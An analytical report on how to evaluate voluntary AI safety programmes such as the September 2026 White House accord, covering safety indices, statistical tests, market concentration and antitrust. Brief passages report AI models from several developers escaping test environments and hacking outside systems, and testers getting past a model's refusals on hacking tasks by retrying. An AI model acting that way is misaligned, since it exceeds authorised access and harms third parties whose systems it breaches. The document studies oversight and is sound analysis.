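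The safety index is probably harder to game in this way, because companies don't know how much weight a reviewer will give each indicator. This is an advantage of expert judgement, but the same discretion makes the grades hard to check. Companies would find it harder to prepare answers for show if a scorecard combined fixed questions with a few revealed only after evidence collection has closed.

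### Why a trend doesn't identify its cause

Even if both series had risen steadily, they would not show whether a pledge, a law, a customer or the index itself caused the rise. Bommasani and colleagues call this kind of attribution "notoriously difficult", since companies rarely explain why they changed and usually have several reasons.

Two studies found evidence that public assessments influence companies. In one, researchers audited three companies' face recognition systems in 2017 and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A year later, those companies had reduced the differences considerably, while two systems that the first audit had not covered still had large ones. This suggests that being named contributed to the improvement. In the other study, a researcher read the internal documents of a digital rights index, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14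 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies.

The first approach gives only weak evidence for the transparency index. In 2024, three of the nine companies in both later editions were new to the index (IBM, Mistral and Writer), and they scored 64, 55 and 56. The other six, which had also been scored in 2023, averaged 54. Being named in an earlier edition therefore seems to have made little difference, which fits the idea that companies disclosed more mainly because they were asked for a report. But the newcomers had also been able to read the 2023 indicators, and all three were willing to take part.

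Comparing signatories with other companies can also mislead. In 2025, companies that had signed the EU's code of practice at least in part scored 11 points higher on average than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues think the code came too late to have affected how much companies disclosed, so the signatories were probably more open to begin with.

All 16 White House signatories had promised to protect their model weights, but Wang and colleagues found that 11 had published nothing relevant by the end of 2024. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed how they guard against theft. Wan and colleagues credit the index, because some companies published this information for it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different criteria and covered different sets of companies. But if Wan and colleagues are right, anyone comparing disclosures before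 and after the pledge would have credited the pledge with disclosures that the index prompted.

Legal requirements will make the next editions harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and others published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so Meta's better grade may be due more to legislation than to any voluntary programme. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's requirement for a public summary of training data to raise scores in the 2026 edition of their index.

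Evaluators can look for a programme's effect by comparing the indicators it covers with those it doesn't, within the same company. The White House pledge covered bug bounties and protection against theft, but not water use or the cost of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signatories went from satisfying 40% of the covered indicators to 60%, and from 30% of the others to 40%. The extra gain on the covered indicators is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. If a company became more open or more secretive overall, both groups would be affected, so the change would largely cancel out.

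The estimate would be too high if companies had only promised things they already planned to do, or if a new law covered the same items as the pledge. It would be too low if the pledge had made companies more open about everything. The estimate also requires using the same indicators from before the pledge until well after it, and only nine of Stanford's have stayed the same for that long.

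## When a few companies are most of the system

Comparing indicators within each company is attractive partly because there are few companies to compare with one another. Responsible Care had about 180 members, while the July 2026 AI Safety Index covers nine companies, perhaps only three of which can build the most capable models. With so few developers, the result of an evaluation depends heavily on how the evaluator combines their data, and no developer is a clean control for the others.

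### How many companies are there?

Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, covers five American developers, which Epoch AI believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI also counts smaller companies as frontier developers if their models are globally competitive. That would include the leading Chinese companies, but its staff know the American industry better, so they started there.

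The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its safety index partly for geographical spread, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek in this edition although the company had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection.

The five American developers are far from equal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each one used for research, training and running its models in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips:

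| Developer | Millions of H100s | 90% interval | Share of the five | Safety index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 2.01 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 2.66 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 1.32 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 0.65 |

Together these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026). Ownership is more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owning 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use. A programme for the companies that could physically cut off a training run would therefore need a different list of members. Only two of the five owners, Google and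 Meta, signed the White House accord in September 2026.

OpenAI has by far the most chatbot use, but Anthropic has more revenue. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 61 billion of the 76 billion visits to six chatbots in September 2026. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Revenue figures can also be unreliable. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) describes a large downward correction in October.

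Economists often turn shares like these into an effective number of companies,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is company $i$'s share. Five equal companies give exactly 5. The computing shares in the table give 4.5, so by that measure the five are fairly evenly matched. The chatbot visits give about 1.5, because one company has four-fifths of them.

### How long the lead lasts

Estimates of the other developers' lag range from about two months to ten. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, the gap was about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were private, so a developer could not have prepared for those.

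*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong analysing 17 tests, shows the same pattern. Open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 on public ones. An evaluator should therefore trust the longer estimates more, at least for general ability.

Other estimates cover different models or skills. Epoch AI (2026) found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a hacking gap of 6 to 7 months in October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that Chinese models could fall as much as nine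 months behind.

Open-weight and Chinese developers aren't the same group. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models too, and Alibaba offers some of its models only through an interface.

The gap limits how long a few companies can be the whole system. Suppose a signatory's model is the first that can plan a serious cyberattack, and an open-weight model can do the same six months later. The signatories' safeguards are then the only ones that matter for those six months, a quarter of the first two years. After that, an attacker can download the other model. Its developer can't monitor what the attacker does with it, and refusals may not help much. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

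AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A programme that includes only the leading companies can still be valuable if it makes them warn the people who maintain vulnerable software, and if those people use the extra months to prepare. An evaluation that covers only the developers would miss this benefit.

### Which average?

The nine scores in the July 2026 safety index can support almost any verdict from mediocre to failing:

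| How the evaluator combines the scores | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the top three | 2.32 | C+ |
| Five American developers, weighted by computing power | 1.96 | C− |
| Five American developers, counted equally | 1.78 | C− |
| All nine, counted equally | 1.27 | D |
| Lowest score | 0.33 | F |

If harm grows with use, the evaluator should weight companies by their share of use. For example, a chatbot with ten times as many users can mislead roughly ten times as many people with bad medical advice. Computing power is only a rough measure of use, since about half of OpenAI's went to research and training in 2025. Chatbot visits are a better measure, and they put 81% of the weight on OpenAI. The average would then be between 1.91 and 2.35, whether the companies behind the other five chatbots all scored as low as Mistral (0.33) or as high as Anthropic (2.66). For this kind of harm,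 a programme that doesn't change OpenAI can therefore have little effect on the industry average.

The lowest score is a better guide if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe. If developer $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of causing one in a given year, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight developers each have a 0.1% chance and the ninth has a 2% chance, for a total of 2.8%. Halving the risk at all eight lowers the total to 2.4%, while halving it at the ninth alone lowers the total to 1.8%. The lowest score is a shortcut for this calculation that works well only when one developer is much more dangerous than the rest.

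But a careless company with a weak model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, so the evaluator should take the minimum only among developers whose models are capable enough to cause one. The minimum is Google DeepMind's 2.01 among the top three, xAI's 0.65 among the five with the most computing power, and Mistral's 0.33 among all nine. As the other developers catch up, the relevant minimum can fall from 2.01 to 0.33 without any company becoming less careful.

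The mean of the top three suits dangers that only the most advanced models pose, such as AI that speeds up its own developer's research. An evaluator who uses it has to choose the three companies by capability, since choosing them by safety score guarantees a flattering result. In this case both methods select roughly the same companies. On Epoch AI's overall capability index in May 2026, the best listed models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic scored between 156 and 159. But Meta's best scored 155, well within the margin of error, and including Meta would lower the mean safety score from 2.32 to 2.07.

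Counting all nine companies equally shows whether a practice has spread from one to another, but it is a poor measure of danger because a small developer counts as much as OpenAI.

The choice matters just as much for judging a programme. Suppose an accord raises each of the top three scores by 0.3 and changes nothing else. The top-three mean rises by 0.3, the computing-weighted mean by 0.22 and the plain mean by 0.1, while the minimum does not change. Supporters and critics could each cite a true figure that supports their case, so the evaluator should specify the harm being assessed and choose the weights before seeing the results.

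Revenue weights also change quickly in this industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the end of 2025 and $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's part of that grew from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion, or from 30% to 62%. Weighting the two companies' July scores by revenue gives 2.39 with the earlier shares and 2.52 with the later ones. The average rises by about 0.12 although both calculations use the same scores. A shift of customers to a safer company may be a real gain, but it is not evidence that any company improved. It helps to report the average with both the old and the new weights.

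### A test with nine companies

Five of the nine companies in the index signed the September accord: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Nvidia, the sixth signatory, is not in the index. Suppose the institute scores all nine again in 2027, and the signatories have improved more than the others. A permutation test is the natural way to ask whether this could be chance, because it doesn't need a large sample. It works as follows:

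1. Calculate the signatories' average improvement minus the other companies' average improvement.
2. Pretend that a different five companies signed, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat this for every possible group of five. There are $\binom{9}{5} = 126$ of them, including the real one.
4. Count how many groups give a difference at least as large as the real one, and divide by 126.

The result is a one-sided p-value, the probability of a difference at least this favourable to the signatories if the accord had no effect and every group of five had been equally likely to sign. It cannot be below 1/126, or about 0.008, however large the improvement.

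Getting near that limit requires the signatories to improve more than the non-signatories in almost every comparison. Five signatories and four non-signatories make 20 pairs, each with one company from each group. If the evaluator uses only the order of the nine improvements, the p-value is 0.008 when the signatory improved more in all 20 pairs, 0.032 when it did so in 18, and 0.056 when it did so in 17. The last is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a single signatory that improved less than three of the non-signatories can be enough to produce it.

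Grading more indicators doesn't solve this. The index has 37 indicators for each of the nine companies, or 333 in all, but each company decided only once whether to sign, so there are at most nine independent decisions.

The test's other weakness is worse, because signing was far from random. The institute finished collecting evidence for the July scores almost four months before the accord, and the five future signatories already averaged 1.78, compared with 0.64 for the other four companies. Only three of the 126 possible groups of five have an average as high as the signatories', so the test gives a p-value of 3/126, or 0.024. Many researchers would call that difference statistically significant, but the accord can't have caused it.

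Comparing improvements instead of scores removes any lasting difference between signatories and non-signatories, but it does not remove the effects of later changes in only one group's circumstances. All five American companies in the index signed the accord. The four that did not are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) or French (Mistral). If a new American law, a lawsuit or pressure from American customers leads the five to improve in 2027, the data will look the same as if the accord had worked. The evaluator cannot adjust for country, because a company's country already shows whether it signed.

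If only American companies could realistically have signed, an evaluator running a permutation test should reshuffle signatures only within each country. All five American companies signed and no others did, so only one arrangement is possible and the p-value is always 1.

It would help to include American companies that stayed out of the accord. Amazon and Microsoft both have frontier safety frameworks, and neither signed. If the institute scored them too, there would be seven American developers and 21 ways to choose five signatories, so the lowest possible p-value would be 1/21, or 0.048. The result could then be significant at the 5% level, but only if the actual signatories differed more from the other two companies than any other choice of five would. However, Amazon and Microsoft also rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are suppliers as well as competitors.

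A non-significant result from nine companies is therefore weak evidence that the accord failed. Evidence about particular decisions, such as why a company delayed a launch, is usually more informative than another average across the companies.

### Why a rival is not an untouched control

A difference-in-differences study also relies on the assumption that one company's decision to join does not affect another company's outcome, which statisticians call "no interference". This assumption is very unlikely to hold for companies that compete for the same customers and engineers, though it might be roughly true of households in a trial of energy letters.

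Take two developers, A and B, which each have half the market and would both score 50 out of 100 for safety without an accord. A signs and B does not. As a result A tests its models for longer, which raises its score to 60. What B does next could go either way. If customers start to expect longer tests, B has to follow, at least partly. If they only want the newest model, B can cut its own testing, launch first and take customers from A. The numbers here are invented:

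| | A's caution raises the norm | A's caution hands B the market |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 50 → 60 | 50 → 60 |
| B's score | 50 → 56 | 50 → 44 |
| A's market share | 50% → 50% | 50% → 35% |
| Difference-in-differences | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − (−6) = 16 |
| Market-weighted average | 50 → 58 | 50 → 49.6 |

The usual comparison makes the accord look four times as effective in the case where it did slight harm, because B's decline counts in the accord's favour.

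With two companies, the evaluator at least knows that the missing fact is how B would have behaved if A had not signed. With nine, there are $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations of signatories and non-signatories. Each could lead to different behaviour at every company, but the evaluator can observe only the one that happens.

AI companies say publicly that they react to one another. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. None offered to go first, and all three would require several well-resourced companies, including some in China, to stop at the same time under identical terms that outsiders could verify.

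Some rivals also depend on each other commercially. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic slowed down and needed less capacity, xAI could have more computing power for its own models, or SpaceX could have less money to spend on them.

American safety measures can affect Chinese developers too, so their distance doesn't necessarily make them a better control group. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) among the pressures on Chinese companies. If the accord led signatories to guard their models more closely, some non-signatories would have fewer outputs to train on.

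An evaluator can still look for the direction of the interference. After a signatory delays a launch, they can check whether rivals brought their own launches forward, whether those rivals tested for fewer days than they had for their previous model, and whether users moved to them in the following weeks. A rival that launches early after cutting its tests fits the harmful case, particularly if its staff had planned a longer test. A shift in users alone is weaker evidence, since they may simply prefer the rival's model. A few such episodes are too few for a precise estimate, but an evaluator could use them to judge whether the 4 or the 16 is more misleading.

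### Fewer companies to persuade, and fewer to lose

Having so few companies makes a safety programme easier to organise. Basu describes the technology leaders crowded around a single White House table to sign the September accord, whereas the chemical association could never have got its 180 chief executives round one table. Monitoring is also simpler, because six companies form 15 pairs that could watch each other, while 180 form 16,110.

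Free riding is also harder to hide in a small group, which helped the nuclear operators. If one of six companies skips a safety test, journalists and competitors can name it. A scorecard can also cover all six companies rather than a sample.

But losing one member does far more damage to an AI programme than it did to Responsible Care, which kept more than 99% of its members when a chemical company left. If OpenAI left an AI programme, the programme would lose over a quarter of the computing power used by the five American developers and about four-fifths of the chatbot visits.

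One exit can also cause others, especially when companies make their promises depend on what competitors do. Suppose five developers promise to test every major model for a month. Two will continue only if all four others do, and another two only if at least three others do. If the fifth leaves, the two strictest leave as well. The remaining two then have only each other, so they leave too. Before the first exit, four of the five would have told an evaluator they were willing to continue under some conditions, yet none did. Asking each company what would make it stop is a better way to judge how stable such a programme is than counting signatures.

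Concentration is also a problem for the evaluators. An AI tester who upsets one of five developers may lose a fifth of the possible clients and access to models that nobody else can provide, whereas a chemical auditor can look for another client among hundreds of firms. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies about each outside evaluator's financial ties to the company, role in its governance and commercial dependence on it, and those questions are worth asking in every evaluation.

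Confidentiality is also harder to maintain. Researchers often protect companies by publishing only an average. If the average covers two companies, each can use its own figure to work out its rival's exactly. With four, each can work out the average of the other three, which may still make them refuse to share sensitive data.

### When cooperation looks like collusion

A promise by leading developers to slow down together might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. It might also be an agreement among competitors to offer customers less, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

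*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The subscribers filed the suit on 18 September, 11 days before all four companies signed the White House accord.

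Companies' public support for the same policy is fairly weak evidence of an agreement between them, because each can reach the same view independently. American law generally allows a company to copy a competitor's decision if the two have not agreed to act together. The legal risk is greater if rivals discuss launch dates or promise one another to wait. Yet a simultaneous pause would need such a promise, since none of the leading companies has offered to pause first.

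The companies disagree about how much antitrust law is holding them back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts as *AI & Antitrust*. Most of these experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

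Guidance seems the better first step. It could make clear that companies may share information about a dangerous fault or agree on a test method, but would still decide prices and launch dates on their own. A broad exemption would be much easier to abuse in an industry where a few companies could agree to protect their lead. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the courts, so it may not be enough for a joint pause.

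Antitrust law also affects what an evaluator can find out. A memo showing that one developer delayed a launch because a competitor had promised to do the same would be excellent evidence that a programme had spread caution, but it would be just as useful to lawyers suing on behalf of subscribers. Companies that expect to be sued therefore have good reason to avoid writing such memos and to refuse interviews about their contacts with rivals. Holding safety talks through a government institute, with published agendas and minutes, would reduce the legal risk and give the evaluator a dated record.

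## The White House accord of September 2026: planning the evaluation in advance

The six companies that signed the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and their first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026. An evaluator who starts before then can still record the companies' existing practices and decide what would count as success. Nobody did this for the 2023 commitments, so researchers now have to search web archives for evidence of earlier practices.

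### A pledge that the industry drafted

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the accord during a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) traces the idea to a conversation there with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before President Trump's lunch for technology leaders on 29 September. Huang and government officials helped shape the text. Although the accord carries the White House's name, it is close to the kind of scheme that firms write for themselves, which Harrison compared to students marking their own exam.

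Trump signed it that day with Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

News reports use two names for the document. The version that Trump published is called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, who explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) and several others call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as layers:

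1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

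The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and originally had no timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out dates that the companies agreed in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee, but there is no deadline for auditors to complete any work.

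LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary, which seems the better description.

The dates came out of a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 120 days should end around mid-February, shortly after the companies' second deadline.

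### A first step, or a way to avoid a law?

Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Its text also allows that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied. Basu reported that he said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

A law may not follow the accord soon. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive".

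In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics doubt that the companies will do much under these terms. Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers can reduce the harm. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less dismissive of voluntary schemes, but argues that this one will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

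An evaluation could help to settle this argument because the views predict different results. If Wheeler is right, the companies will hire their auditors on time and give them narrow jobs. If Pascal is right, the signatories will do no better than Microsoft and Amazon, which face the same courts and legislatures. If the accord's supporters are right, some signatories will accept outside checks that no law requires and that non-signatories have not accepted.

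### Recording what the companies did before

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. All six had published frontier safety frameworks, which could supply much of a "roadmap". Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Without a baseline, an evaluator could easily mistake all of this for an effect of the accord.

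The baseline should cover three dates:

- 30 September 2025, to show the background trend.
- 30 April 2026, before the summer's run of disclosures about AI models hacking outside systems.
- 15 September 2026, after most of those disclosures but before the dinner at which Zuckerberg had the idea.

Any change between April and mid-September can't be an effect of the accord.

Archived web pages can supply the companies' published policies. For the rest, the evaluator would ask each company for dated documents, such as the rules of its board committees, its contracts with outside testers and a chart showing who reported to whom in September. The chart matters because a company could rename an existing safety group in December and present it as the new internal team. The evaluator should store copies and publish the baseline scores before 31 December if possible, because people who have made a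 promise tend to remember their earlier arrangements as better than they were.

### Hiring an auditor is the easy part

A company can meet every December and January deadline without changing how it builds AI. The evaluator therefore needs to record form (whether the team, auditor or committee exists) separately from substance (what it can do, and what happens as a result). The table has one measure of form and four of substance for each commitment.

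| Commitment | Form | Scope | Access | Publication | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December; standards by 31 January | Standards cover models that only staff use | Monitors see full records of what AI agents did | Company publishes the limits it has set | A breach of a limit stopped a training run or launch |
| Internal team | Team exists by 31 December | Team checks every frontier model | Team reads records without asking the staff it checks | Company publishes how many faults the team found and fixed | Managers fixed a fault or delayed a launch because of the team |
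| External auditor | Company hires one by 31 December | Auditor chooses what to examine | Auditor sees unredacted records and interviews staff in private | Auditor publishes its conclusions without needing approval | Company fixed serious faults by an agreed date |
| Board committee | Committee meets by 31 January | Remit covers training as well as launches | Auditor reports to it without managers in the room | Company names the members and their ties to it | Committee changed a decision that managers had made |

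Each of the 16 measures of substance is worth one point. The measures of form earn no points, because counting them would let a company offset a powerless auditor by holding a meeting.

The last column is for dated events, because written powers are weak evidence that anyone will use them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the problem, and hiring more of them would not have helped unless managers had to listen. Some companies may go a year without a serious fault, so the evaluator should mark these measures "unknown" if nothing tested them.

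The external auditor needs the closest attention. The companies agreed the deadlines in early December, which leaves about four weeks to hire people for work that few can do. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, calls for rules for auditors under the accord, partly to stop those who do poor work from undercutting those who do it properly. Without such rules, a company could choose the firm offering the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The evaluator should record how many people each auditor assigned and for how many days, and use the measures of routine outside testing to track what happens after the first contract ends.

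### Who else is under the same pressure

Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious comparison companies, but two are barely enough for a permutation test. Both supply computing power to some of the signatories and signed the 2023 commitments, and either could still join the accord or copy parts of it.

Several other programmes affect the same companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The Dumfries House Principles followed a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. LaCasse describes ten broad principles, including keeping humans in control and making models "safe, honest and transparent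 by design", and says it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

| Company | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign | Not named |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not named | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Not named | Not named |
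| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Not named | Not named |

"Not named" means only that the two reports do not mention the company as a signatory, so the evaluator should check the full lists.

Google and Microsoft are useful to compare because both signed the Dumfries principles, but of the two, only Google signed the accord and only Microsoft signed the Paris Call. If Google gives its auditor wider powers than Microsoft does, neither of the other two pledges can easily explain the difference, though the companies differ in many other ways that might. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three, so a new promise of outside testing at either company could come from the accord or from the Paris Call.

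The summer's incidents are a stronger rival explanation than either pledge. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. Any sensible company would tighten its controls after such incidents, even if the president had not asked it to. OpenAI also faces a class action over its models' hack of Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors in its stock market listing prospectus about unpredictable legal claims.

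If the incidents were the main cause, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI should have improved their controls most and started before mid-September. Improvement at all six companies after the signing would suggest that the accord was the main cause. The test is imperfect because Google, Nvidia and xAI could also have learned from their rivals' incidents.

Laws overlap with the accord too. California and New York require safety frameworks, so the accord deserves no credit for "minimum internal standards" that only restate a framework. The EU's code of practice already asks signatories to assign board-level responsibility for overseeing risk. The FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluators, and Democrats take control of Congress in January, so a company might also hire an auditor to persuade the new Congress that a law is unnecessary.

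Washington had been discussing rules with many of the accord's companies before the accord. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about regulating frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). As long as the rulebook stays private, outsiders can't tell whether the companies had already agreed to some of the accord's steps. The Super Intelligence Force, however, negotiated the accord's deadlines, so it makes sense to evaluate the accord and the task force as one programme.

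### What the accord could still get credit for

| Commitment | Main rival causes | What an evaluator could still credit to the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The summer's incidents, lawsuits, state and EU law | Very little, except limits that go beyond the law and the company's older framework |
| Internal team | The summer's incidents | New powers at companies that had disclosed no incident |
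| External auditor | METR's earlier work, the Paris Call, the FRONTIER Act | First audits at Nvidia and xAI; wider powers for auditors at Google and Meta |
| Board committee | The EU's code, Anthropic's planned listing | A direct line from the auditor to independent directors, if the company had none before |

The fourth commitment may be the most informative. An AI company that has just had an embarrassing incident would improve its monitoring anyway, but it has less reason to let an outsider report to its directors without managers present. However, any company that lists on an American stock exchange needs an audit committee of independent directors, and Google, Meta and Nvidia already have one. A committee that only adds safety to its agenda should get no points until someone can show what it did about safety.

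Dates will also help, because none of the other pledges or laws above sets 31 December 2026 as a deadline for hiring a safety auditor. If Nvidia and xAI both hire their first one in the last week of December, the accord almost certainly explains the timing. But it might only have brought the hiring forward by three months, if the companies would otherwise have hired the same auditors in March. To find out, the evaluator could ask when each company first contacted its auditor and whether it had already set aside money for the contract.

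Staff interviews could settle some of the remaining cases. If an engineer said that a proposal for an independent audit had been stuck for a year and that managers approved it the week after the lunch, that would be better evidence than another comparison of scores. The evaluator should ask similar questions at Microsoft and Amazon, where a memo citing the accord would be evidence of a spillover.

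### Deciding now what would count as success

Medical researchers often register a trial's main measure before they see any results, so that they can't later pick whichever measure looks best. An evaluator of the accord could do the same by posting the 16 measures and the rules below on a public registry that records the date. The checks would follow this timetable:

- Early January and early February 2027: did each company meet the deadlines? This covers form only.
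- 30 June 2027: what did the auditors' contracts allow, and has any auditor reported?
- 29 September 2027: full scores for all the companies, and a first verdict.
- 29 September 2029: the same scores again, and a final verdict.

The last date is deliberately late because the companies made a moral promise to a president who leaves office in January 2029, and a practice that lasted only until then would not be a systemic change.

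The evaluator would score the six signatories and six companies outside the accord (Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai), then compare the scores with the baseline of 15 September 2026. A point counts as "creditable" if the evaluator has dated evidence that the accord prompted the change, or has checked the rival causes and found that none of them explains it.

| Verdict | Result |
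|---|---|
| Failure | No more than one signatory has gained at least 4 of the 16 points, whatever the cause |
| Cause unclear | At least two signatories have gained 4 points, but no more than one has gained 4 creditable points |
| Local change | At least two signatories have gained 4 creditable points |
| Systemic change | At least five signatories and four outsiders have gained 4 creditable points, no outsider has lost 4, and all this still holds in 2029 |

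A company that starts with more than 12 of the 16 points can't gain four, so reaching 16 would count as a sufficient gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all six signatories meet every deadline, so the White House can truthfully announce that every company has kept its promises. By September 2027 the signatories have gained 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1 points, of which the evaluator can credit 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0 to the accord. Four signatories have improved a good deal, but only two have gained enough points that can be credited to the accord, so the verdict is local change.

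The cut-off of four points is a judgement, and others might reasonably prefer three or six. Anyone who objects to it should say so before the first scores come out. The test for systemic change is very demanding, and the accord will probably fail it, because to pass, the accord would have to influence companies in France and China that had no part in it. But those companies also build powerful models, and a lower standard would let a programme pass even if a large part of the industry stayed the same.

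### Who could run the evaluation

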